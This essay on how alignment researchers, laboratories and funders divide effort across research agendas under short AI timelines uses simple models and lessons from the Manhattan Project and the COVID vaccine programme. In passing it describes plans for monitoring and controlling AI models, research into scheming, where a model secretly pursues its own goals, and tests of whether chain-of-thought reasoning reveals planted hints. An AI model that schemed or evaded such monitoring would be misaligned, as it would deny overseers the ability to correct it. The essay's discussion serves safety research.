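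Counts also go out of date. Both sources estimate that the field grows by about 20% a year, so a year-old count would miss roughly one in six of the people working in it. Arb Research's review ends in November 2025, before the Alignment Project made its first grants. Neither source measures how many senior people could lead more work, or how much of an agenda's labour AI agents now do. Before accepting a job, a researcher can learn more by asking the agenda's leader what the next person would do, and what would happen to that work if nobody took the post.

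### What organisations have chosen, and why

Google DeepMind links its choice of methods to short timelines more directly than the other organisations discussed here. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, it calls its approach "anytime", meaning it wants to be able to put protections in place quickly whenever they are needed. It thinks powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so it focuses on methods that fit easily into the way it already trains models. It accepts that other approaches could offer stronger and more general theoretical guarantees, but is unsure whether they will be ready in time.

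Google DeepMind's strategy narrows the kind of method it uses without relying on one agenda. It plans to train models to behave well and, in case that fails, to limit the harm by monitoring them and restricting what they can access. It also leaves some problems for later, including new risks from superintelligence, mainly because it expects capabilities to grow without large jumps rather than because timelines may be short. Gradual growth would let it prepare for only the next few generations of models at a time. A sudden jump would make that decision look bad, even if the jump came late.

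The emphasis on practical methods has since grown. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar described their team at Google DeepMind as "fully in the midgame" and more focused on getting its work into production. They still recommended the 2025 paper as the best account of their overall approach.

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Hobbhahn also plans for short timelines. He imagines a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and won't accept a delay of more than three months. His first priorities include monitoring, control, better evaluations, security and research into scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues its own goals. He puts fundamental work on interpretability and scalable oversight second because he thinks relying on working out the fundamentals first is too risky with so little time, though he would still like that work to continue.

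He deliberately avoids relying on one method in his first priorities. If models keep reasoning in text that people can read, monitoring that text should be the main defence, with control as the backup. If they stop, control should become the main defence and monitoring the backup. He also wants to know whether different protections, such as monitors that read a model's outputs and probes that read its activations, fail in the same cases. One reader objected that the plan assumes governments won't act in time and so leaves out work that could make them act. The next person may do more good by doing that work than by slightly improving a monitor, but a ranking of technical agendas wouldn't include it.

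Short timelines had a different effect on AE Studio, a software and data science consultancy. It had been using its profits to develop brain-computer interfaces, partly in the hope that people with enhanced abilities could solve alignment. When its timelines shortened, it began working on alignment directly. It spread its effort over neglected ideas because it suspected that the leading agendas might be local maxima, meaning that they were better than similar approaches but that a better one could be found only by trying something very different.

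AE Studio listed ten such ideas, including copying the mechanisms behind human empathy, using brain signals to train AI systems, and persuading governments to fund alignment research. Some of these suit a short timeline much better than others. Its researchers could test ideas about empathy on existing language models, but mapping human values from brain recordings would first require better devices. By late 2025, Arb Research estimated that 15 people were working on AE Studio's neglected approaches. The company entered the field out of urgency, but its reason for choosing unusual agendas would apply just as well if transformative AI were thirty years away.

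Anthropic doesn't cite a timeline as the reason for its recommended research directions. It asked members of its alignment team to describe problems they thought were important and published the results as a "tasting menu" for outside researchers. The main criterion was whether developers would find the work useful for making future systems safe. The list includes control, scalable oversight, honesty, resistance to attacks and removing dangerous knowledge from models. Anthropic would like to see progress in many of these areas but lacks the capacity to pursue them itself. This makes the list more useful to the next researcher than a ranking by importance would be, although readers can't tell how many others have already responded to it.

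Large funders have also spread their money. Arb Research lists a call from Coefficient Giving, then known as Open Philanthropy, that offered $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research, an average of about $1.9 million each. Coefficient Giving is also listed as a funder of agendas as different as unlearning, character training and the learning-theoretic agenda. But a funder can support many areas and still divide its money unevenly. The grant to Resolution, of up to $160 million, could be four times as large as that whole call, though Resolution is spreading the money over several bets.

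The Alignment Project offers up to £1 million to researchers from any discipline. Its backers include government institutes in Britain, Canada and Australia as well as OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first 60 projects came from eight countries, and a second round was due to open. The project's stated purpose of keeping future systems understandable and under control is a reason to fund alignment research whether timelines are short or long.

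Short timelines led Google DeepMind and Hobbhahn to favour methods that developers can use soon, but neither chose a single agenda. Timelines may not be the whole reason for this preference. A company would probably prefer methods that fit its existing training process even if its timeline were twenty years, because they are easier to adopt. Outsiders could better judge whether timelines determined an organisation's choices if it stated which projects a ten-year shift in its median date would lead it to add or drop.

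### What a researcher, a laboratory and a funder should each do

A researcher can specialise completely without narrowing the field, so the main question is where their work would add most, given their abilities and who already works there. Someone with offers from several agendas could first rule out those where they would be much less productive, then compare how many people work on the others, and only then consider which is most likely to succeed. Most career advice starts with the chance of success, which makes sense only if all the agendas have about the same number of people.

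A laboratory has to decide whether to release particular models, and it can't tell a regulator or the public that its safety method will be ready in four years. It needs something it can use now, but that doesn't justify working only on methods that are ready now.

Suppose that each year a company has a 25% chance of building a model that requires a much stronger safety method. Method A is ready now and would have a 40% chance of working. Method B would have a 70% chance but needs three years of work from the whole safety team. If everyone supports A, the chance of success is 40%. If everyone works on B, that model will probably arrive before B is ready, and the chance of success is only 30%. If part of the team develops B while the rest maintain A, A's chance of working drops to 35% and B takes four years, but the overall chance of success rises to 49%, assuming the company can use both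 methods and their failures are independent.

A higher yearly risk makes B less likely to be ready in time. Above about 42% a year, which means a median of 15 months until the dangerous model arrives, the company should put everyone on A. The need for a usable method therefore supports full concentration only when the danger is very close, and otherwise supports keeping one method ready while developing another.

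Unlike independent institutes, laboratories can also move people into safety from the rest of the company. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of all staff at the highest of five large developers and less than 1% at the lowest. Moving 1% of all staff into safety would enlarge the first company's safety team by more than a fifth and more than double the second's. Not all of those employees could do alignment research, and experienced researchers would have to train them. But when a laboratory decides how to divide its present safety team among agendas, it is treating the team's size as fixed, although it could make the team larger.

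Funders are in the best position to fill gaps, partly because they can pay for a whole team at once. Suppose a third agenda has nobody working on it, and has a potential 20% chance of success but needs 40 people to reach it. Its progress follows the critical-mass curve, on which the first few people achieve very little. If one person joins, the overall chance of success rises by about 0.03 percentage points, less than half of what that person would add as the 81st on the favourite. If ten people join together, the chance rises by 2.1 points, almost four times the 0.56 points they would add to the favourite. Each of the ten could be right to refuse to join alone, and the agenda would stay empty until someone offered to hire them all.

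A grant of £1 million, the most the Alignment Project offers, would pay ten people £100,000 each for a year. That is enough to start such a team but not to sustain it, so the funder would also need a plan for the second year. Researchers will be reluctant to leave secure jobs for an agenda whose money may run out before they have learned anything.

An empty agenda isn't necessarily a good one, though, because capable people may have looked at it and found no useful first step. Before paying for ten researchers, a funder can ask people who left the agenda, or decided against joining it, why they did so. If they say that there were no jobs, or that journals and employers didn't value the work, money could solve the problem. If they say that every approach they tried failed for the same reason, the funder should look for a new idea before funding a new team. The funder also has to find out what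 other funders are planning, since two of them may notice the same gap and both fill it.

A laboratory's roles as employer and funder can conflict. By offering high salaries for work on its current models, it may hire the few people who could have led a neglected agenda elsewhere, even though each hire makes sense for the laboratory. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project pays for some variety in outside research, but money can't replace a senior researcher who has already left a smaller agenda.

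### When everyone picks the same favourite

If each person joins the agenda they think is most likely to succeed, the field can become too narrow without anyone deciding that it should.

Disagreement among researchers gives some protection against too many of them joining one agenda. Suppose 100 researchers choose between the same two agendas, with potential chances of 0.30 and 0.20, and 30 people are enough to reach 63% of either agenda's potential. If each researcher judges both agendas independently, with the typical error of 0.15 used earlier, about 68 will prefer the first and 32 the second. If they follow these judgements, the chance that at least one agenda succeeds is 0.365, very close to the best possible 0.369. If they all rely instead on the same well-made ranking, which correctly puts the first agenda ahead, all 100 will join it and the chance falls to 0.289. Better information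 lowers the chance of success here because it removes the disagreement that spread researchers across both agendas.

Alignment researchers read the same forums, and many newcomers start from the same reviews and lists of recommended problems. A sudden change in timelines makes relying on the same sources more dangerous, since people who feel rushed have less time to form their own view and more reason to adopt someone else's. The thousands of people who finish fellowships each year could all take the same advice within a few months.

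Kitcher, whose success curves these examples use, argued that scientists competing for credit may divide their work better than scientists who follow the most promising method. A researcher who wants to be the one who succeeds shares that chance with everyone else on the agenda, so a less promising agenda with fewer people becomes attractive. If the 90 researchers in the first example all chose this way, about 61 would work on the favourite and 29 on the second agenda, which is fairly close to the best division of 53 and 37. People who care only about preventing a disaster don't have this motive, so they can reach a similar result only if they consider how many people already work on each agenda.

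Researchers who check which agendas are short of staff can still overcorrect if they all respond at once. Suppose that all 80 people on the favourite read that the second agenda is short of staff, and 60 of them switch. The favourite now has 20 people and the second agenda has 70, and the chance that at least one succeeds has fallen from 0.32 to 0.30. If only 27 had moved, the chance would have risen to about 0.355. Researchers who couldn't talk to each other would do better to decide at random. If each of the 80 rolled a die and switched only on a one or a two, about 27 would move.

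In practice they can talk to each other. A public register could list each agenda's current staff, open posts and people who have agreed to join, so that the twenty-eighth person would know to stay. Arb Research told a reader that it was considering updating its annual review in real time, which would be a good start. AE Studio has considered analysing a large collection of alignment research to find neglected areas, and the register could include the results. It should also list who can supervise newcomers and each agenda's main assumptions. Without a record of those assumptions, people might move from a crowded agenda to a smaller one that would fail for the same reason.

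Funders could coordinate more easily because there are fewer of them. Before each round of grants, they could share a list of the agendas they intend to support and the good proposals they can't afford. One could then agree to keep a neglected team funded while another pays for a crowded agenda's computing. They should still judge proposals separately before comparing notes. If they start from a shared ranking, a single mistake in it could leave a good agenda with no funder.

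## Deciding when to narrow and when to switch

A funder that starts with several agendas can concentrate in stages, dropping the weakest as evidence comes in and finishing with most of its researchers on one. A near deadline affects when the funder should make each cut.

### What it costs to close an agenda

Closing an agenda frees its researchers for other work but gives up its option value. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) studied managers who could continue two approaches until one was clearly better. The second approach costs money, but it keeps a choice available and protects against the failure of the first.

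Suppose a field will learn in a year whether its favourite agenda works, and there is a 70% chance that it doesn't. The best alternative would then need two years of full effort and would have a 20% chance of working. If a small team has kept the alternative going, it can be ready three years from now. If the field has closed it, hiring staff, rebuilding the tools and relearning what the old team knew will add 18 months, so it will take four and a half years. The small team changes the outcome only if the favourite fails, the alternative works and the deadline falls between those two dates. The table assumes that the deadline has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't already arrived.

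| Median time to the deadline | Chance that it falls between 3 and 4.5 years | Gain in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8% | 1.1 percentage points |
| 2.5 years | 15% | 2.1 points |
| 5 years | 12% | 1.7 points |
| 10 years | 8% | 1.1 points |
| 20 years | 5% | 0.6 points |

The small team is most valuable when the median deadline is about two and a half years away. If the deadline is much closer, nobody can finish the alternative, and if it is much further off, the field has time to rebuild. With the success curve and the 180 researcher-years used earlier, moving five of 100 people off the favourite at two and a half years would lower its chance of success by about half a percentage point. So short timelines can justify putting 95 people on the favourite while making the other five more valuable on the alternative.

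The 18 months is a guess, and the true figure depends on what is lost when a team breaks up. Its members take other jobs and may not come back. Software written for last year's models stops working on new ones unless somebody maintains it. The team also knows things nobody wrote down, such as which published results it doesn't trust and which obvious next step it tried and failed to make work.

### A schedule of cuts

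Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose a procedure called *successive rejects* for problems where only simple regret matters. One of their examples is a mobile phone that tests several noisy channels just before a call and then uses the best. The procedure tries every option equally often, drops the one with the worst record, and repeats this with the remaining options until one is left. With *K* options and *n* trials in all, each surviving option should have had

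(*n* − *K*) / (*L* × (*K* + 1 − *k*))

trials by the end of stage *k*, rounded up, where *L* = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*.

A funder with four agendas, four teams and three years for testing has 48 team-quarters, each being three months of one team's work. *L* is 1.58, and the formula gives running totals of 7, 10 and 14 team-quarters per agenda. Each agenda first gets 7, and the funder drops the weakest. The other three get 3 more each, and the funder drops another. The last two get 4 more each before the final choice. This uses 45 of the 48 team-quarters. The table compares this plan with one on half the budget, assuming that teams from a dropped agenda move to the survivors and that two teams on one agenda do twice as much as one.

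| | 48 team-quarters | 24 team-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Four agendas | 7 each | 4 each |
| Three agendas | 3 more each | 1 more each |
| Two agendas | 4 more each | 2 more each |
| First cut | month 21 | month 12 |
| Second cut | month 28 | month 14 |
| Final choice | month 34 | month 17 |

The last two agendas get the most testing because they are probably the hardest to tell apart. Halving the gap between two options roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to rank them. Audibert and colleagues prove that the procedure is close to the best possible, and a funder can use it without knowing the gaps beforehand.

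A shorter horizon makes a funder more likely to drop the best agenda. Suppose each team-quarter yields a noisy score, and the best agenda's true average is higher than the other three's by half the standard deviation of a single score. The best agenda then has about a 4% chance of coming last at the first cut with 48 team-quarters, and 7% with 24. If it reaches the last stage, its chance of losing to the other remaining agenda is roughly 9% with 48 team-quarters and 17% with 24. But even with 24, all four agendas get a trial, whereas a funder who concentrated from the start would test only one.

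The procedure does not set aside time to build the chosen agenda. If the deadline is three years away and that agenda will need all four teams for 18 months, only 24 team-quarters are available for testing, so the right-hand column applies. If the deadline is two years away, only 8 are available. Each agenda then gets one team-quarter, the funder drops two at once, and the final choice is based on two team-quarters each. A comparison that short would pick the worse of two agendas about 31% of the time, and an agenda with a testing time of a year would not have produced any results. With a two-year deadline, a funder with any earlier evidence for a favourite therefore has good reason to skip the trials.

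Successive rejects also treats all agendas as equal at the start, whatever people already believe about them. A funder can correct for this by counting earlier evidence as team-quarters already completed. Scoring the agendas is harder, because alignment agendas rarely share a measure of progress.

### How the atomic bomb programme narrowed

The leaders of the American atomic bomb programme had to choose among methods without knowing their deadline. They feared that Germany was ahead, and nobody knew when the war would end. They needed either uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which they could make from uranium in a nuclear reactor.

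In May 1942 James Conant, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project, thought five methods were about equally likely to succeed. Three separated uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium by spinning it in centrifuges, passing it as a gas through a very fine barrier (gaseous diffusion), or deflecting it with magnets (the electromagnetic method). The other two made plutonium in a reactor containing either graphite or heavy water. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official 1945 report, recounts that taking all five to production would cost $500 million, but that Conant feared dropping any of them could cause a serious delay. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes his warning that the leaders might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

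The rankings changed repeatedly over the next year. The first row of the table comes from Scherer, and most of the rest comes from the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010).

| Date | Ranking |
|---|---|
| December 1941 | Gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge looked best |
| May 1942 | No method was clearly ahead |
| Autumn 1942 | The electromagnetic method took the lead |
| Mid-November 1942 | The leaders cancelled the centrifuge and placed gaseous diffusion below the electromagnetic method and the pile |
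| Early December 1942 | A review committee put gaseous diffusion first and doubted the electromagnetic method |
| Late summer 1943 | The leaders cut back gaseous diffusion and doubled the electromagnetic plant |

In the autumn of 1942 the programme's executive committee considered pursuing only the electromagnetic method, which the physicist Ernest Lawrence was developing at Berkeley, but Conant dissuaded it. The minutes of the Military Policy Committee (1942) for 10 December show three methods going ahead: a diffusion plant of 4,600 units, the pile at "full blast", and an electromagnetic plant of 500 tanks. A year later, rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted the magnets in the first electromagnetic unit, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the programme, shut it down. The first four units didn't run together until April 1944, four months late, and produced much less than Groves had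 expected.

The same thing happened with smaller choices. In late 1942 the chemical company DuPont ranked water cooling last of four designs for the main plutonium reactors. By the end of February 1943 it had switched to it, because new calculations by Enrico Fermi showed the design was feasible and DuPont's engineers had found serious problems with their first choice, helium.

The Manhattan Project's leaders cancelled the centrifuge on 12 November 1942. Vibration kept breaking parts of the test machine, and a plant might have needed tens of thousands of machines. Scherer notes that the centrifuge later became the preferred method of low-income nations. The leaders were probably still right to cancel it, since even a good method is no use if it can't be ready by the deadline.

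Four methods eventually reached production, but one, thermal diffusion, was not on Conant's list. It uses a temperature difference to enrich uranium slightly. Conant and his superior, Vannevar Bush, had concluded in 1942 that it would take too long, but the Navy kept funding the research. In 1944, with the other uranium methods in trouble, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, suggested using thermal diffusion for the first stage of enrichment. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant with 2,142 columns running, although the Navy's plant had only 100. By the spring of 1945, uranium was going through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then the electromagnetic plant.

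The programme's leaders combined methods they had treated as competitors, and added one they had rejected. Lenfle argues that economists who used the programme as an example of parallel research missed this, and assumed that managers start with a fixed set of approaches and pick a winner. Successive rejects has no step for combining approaches or bringing back a rejected one. An alignment funder should therefore ask what a losing agenda could contribute to the winner before closing it. For example, interpretability tools might fail as a complete safety method but still help human judges in a debate.

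### Keeping a second bomb design

Los Alamos had two main designs for the bomb. The gun fired one piece of nuclear material into another, and implosion used explosives to crush a core from all sides. The gun had priority because it built on familiar weapons, while a small group worked on implosion as a backup.

In April 1944 the laboratory received its first reactor-made plutonium. Its atoms split without being hit, a process called spontaneous fission, five times as often as those in earlier samples. A gun-type plutonium bomb would therefore have gone off too soon and fizzled. By July the scientists were sure of this, and Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. It tested an implosion bomb a year later. If nobody had worked on implosion before July 1944, the plants would have been producing plutonium without a bomb design that could use it.

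When Oppenheimer closed the gun work, the measurements behind the decision were new and might have been wrong. He therefore wanted the laboratory to be able to resume the work at any time in the next month, with no more than a month's delay, and to avoid permanently losing any essential staff or equipment during that time. A research field could close an agenda in the same way, by stopping the work at once but keeping the team together until somebody has checked the result that counted against it.

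### How the vaccine programme narrowed

Operation Warp Speed, the US COVID-19 vaccine programme, did most of its narrowing at the start. Companies around the world had more than 250 vaccines in development, and the government backed six of them, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The six used three platforms, or ways of prompting an immune response, which GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes as a way to reduce risk. By August 2021, regulators had authorised three of the programme's vaccines for emergency use, according to GAO's tracking site (2021).

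Normally more than 65% of vaccine candidates fail, and development takes 10 to 15 years. If six candidates each have a 35% chance of success and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. The true chance was probably lower, since candidates on the same platform may fail together.

Both programmes saved time by starting to build before they knew which method would work best. Vaccine companies ran some trial stages at the same time, and some alongside animal studies, while the government paid for manufacturing as well as research. The bomb programme skipped pilot plants and designed full-size factories based on unfinished research, which contributed to the breakdowns in the electromagnetic plant. An AI company could similarly prepare its training software for two oversight methods while still testing both. It would waste some engineering work on the method it rejected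 but could use the one it chose months sooner.

### Why these examples may mislead

Groves's staff spent about $2.2 billion on the Manhattan Project, and Lenfle describes the programme's resources as almost unlimited. But its leaders warned in June 1942 that they couldn't move quickly without taking scientists and materials from other war work. Alignment funders also face a shortage of people, but they don't have the same power to reassign them.

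The tests were also much clearer. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's pile either sustained a chain reaction or it didn't, and chemists could measure how much uranium-235 a plant had produced. According to its *Methodology Page*, the GAO could send all six vaccine companies the same questionnaire because it was based on a government scale of technological readiness, which alignment funders don't have.

Both programmes are famous because they succeeded. Textbooks would seldom mention a programme that backed five methods and saw them all fail, or one that bet everything on a single method and was right. Scherer acknowledges that nobody has systematic evidence on how widely organisations use parallel strategies, so we can't tell how typical these two are. They are still useful evidence against the claim that a near deadline always calls for backing a single favourite. Groves thought time mattered more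 than money, so he wanted to pursue more than one approach whenever no design stood out.

### Why favourites are hard to drop

The bomb programme's leaders changed their ranking readily, perhaps because several rival laboratories kept bringing them evidence. Engineers working on their own designs seem to find it harder to change their rankings.

Allen (1965), in *Solving Strategies in Parallel Research and Development*, studied three pairs of projects in which an American government agency had paid two laboratories to work on the same problem. One pair designed a large antenna for tracking spacecraft, one designed a vehicle for exploring the moon, and one studied how to transfer signals between beams of light. Every week, the lead engineer on each part of a project estimated the probability of eventually adopting each approach. From these estimates, Allen could see when an approach became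 the favourite and how long the engineers took to give it up. He published the study in a journal in 1966 as *Studies of the problem-solving process in engineering design*.

He found 31 cases in which engineers rejected an approach they had once preferred. On average, they took six or seven weeks to rule it out completely. The longer an approach had been the favourite, the longer they took (*r* = 0.54). The time they took was almost unrelated to how strongly they had preferred it (*r* = 0.03) or how many alternatives they were considering (*r* = −0.04).

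Allen's explanation is that a design becomes more detailed and more connected to other parts of the project as people work on it. Changing a spacecraft's power supply, for instance, means changing the instruments that depend on it. Engineers also become less open to bad news. In several cases they at first ignored a flaw, or spent far more effort on it than an experienced outsider would have thought sensible.

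Some of the delay may have been reasonable. An approach that stays in front for months may be better than one that leads for a week, and rejecting it deserves more care. When a new idea replaced the old one, Allen counted from the week the idea first appeared, so his figure includes the time engineers needed to work out whether it was any good. The correlation also leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained. The study is only moderate evidence of stubbornness, but the pattern would be a problem for alignment whether or not stubbornness caused it. A field that has favoured one agenda for five years will probably be slow to leave it, and delay does more harm when the deadline is near.

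Allen also expected teams that considered more approaches to produce better solutions, but he found the opposite. On the eight problems where the agencies' technical staff rated one laboratory's solution above the other's, the better teams had considered 2.9 approaches on average and the worse teams 4.4. Most of the gap came from approaches added late, of which the better teams averaged 0.5 and the worse teams 1.75. Allen thought late additions resulted from poor early choices, since engineers usually looked for a new approach when the current one ran into trouble. In an earlier study of competing proposals, he and a colleague found that successful teams considered slightly more approaches than unsuccessful ones, 2.1 against 1.7. The two studies fit a policy of looking widely at the start and narrowing later, though eight comparisons are too few to establish it.

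The better teams also compared exactly two approaches 81% of the time, against 58% for the worse teams. Some of the better teams considered many approaches this way, setting one aside each time they brought in another. A review panel could do the same by asking whether the favourite still beats its closest rival, which is easier than ranking ten agendas.

### Setting rules before the results arrive

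Allen's finding is a reason to choose review dates early, before anyone has spent years on the favoured agenda. The dates should depend on how long each agenda takes to test. If an agenda needs nine months to produce any results, a review after three will mostly measure how confident its researchers sound. The funder should also revise the schedule when its planning date changes substantially.

At the same time, the funder can write down which results would lead it to demote its favourite agenda. Choosing the thresholds in advance matters more than their exact values. If the favourite is chain-of-thought monitoring, researchers could plant hints that change a model's answers and count how often its written reasoning mentions them. The funder might decide to demote the agenda if the share falls below half in two successive generations of models. For debate, the trigger could be that judges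 who hear a debate do no better than judges who don't, on questions whose answers the researchers already know.

People who didn't build the favoured agenda should judge whether it has met those conditions. But outsiders make mistakes too, so a bad review is a better reason to shrink an agenda than to close it. The committee that reviewed the bomb programme in late 1942 concluded that Lawrence's electromagnetic method couldn't produce enough uranium-235 to matter, and recommended only a small plant. Conant disagreed and they compromised, and the electromagnetic plant later helped produce the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

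Oppenheimer's order suggests how to decide the smallest effort worth keeping. The funder sets a maximum time for expanding the agenda again, such as three months to have twenty more people doing useful work on it. Meeting that limit probably requires at least two people who could lead the work, in case one leaves, as well as code that runs on current models and a record of what has failed. For a theoretical agenda, three or four people might be enough. The funder can check by sending a newcomer to the team once a year and timing how long they take to contribute. If they take nine months, the agenda is less ready to expand than its budget suggests. The team needn't belong to the same organisation. Thermal diffusion, for example, survived because the Navy was paying for it.

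Switching to a better agenda also has a cost. Suppose a rival produces *r* times as much a year as the favourite, and the field loses *s* years of output while it changes over. With *n* years left, the field gains by switching only if

*n* > *s* × *r*/(*r* − 1).

If switching agendas takes six months, a rival that is 30% better justifies the switch only if more than 26 months remain, and one that is twice as good only if more than 12 remain. As the deadline approaches, a rival needs a bigger lead to justify switching, and eventually no plausible lead is enough.

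Requiring a lead before switching also reduces switching caused by noise. Suppose two agendas are equally good and the funder makes a fresh estimate of each every quarter, with the error of 0.15 used earlier. If it always backs the one with the higher estimate, it will switch about six times in three years. At two months lost per switch, that wastes a third of the time. If it switches only when the rival leads by 0.20, it will switch about twice, and with a required lead of 0.35 it probably won't switch more than once. Combining each new estimate with the old ones would reduce the noise further.

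A group has probably committed too early if its members can't name a result that would change their minds, or if they dropped the alternatives without testing them. Another warning sign is that the group responds to every disappointing result by asking for more time on the same agenda. One extension may be sensible, but the researchers should say what they expect it to show, and a second failure should count for more than the first.

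Frequent changes of direction are a sign of the opposite mistake, dropping agendas too early, especially if the changes follow a new forecast or a popular essay and no experiment has finished since the last one. The AI agents that rejected six approaches in fourteen hours behaved this way, and a funder can do the same over several years. A funder can check for this by listing the agendas it has dropped and counting how many had reached their testing time.
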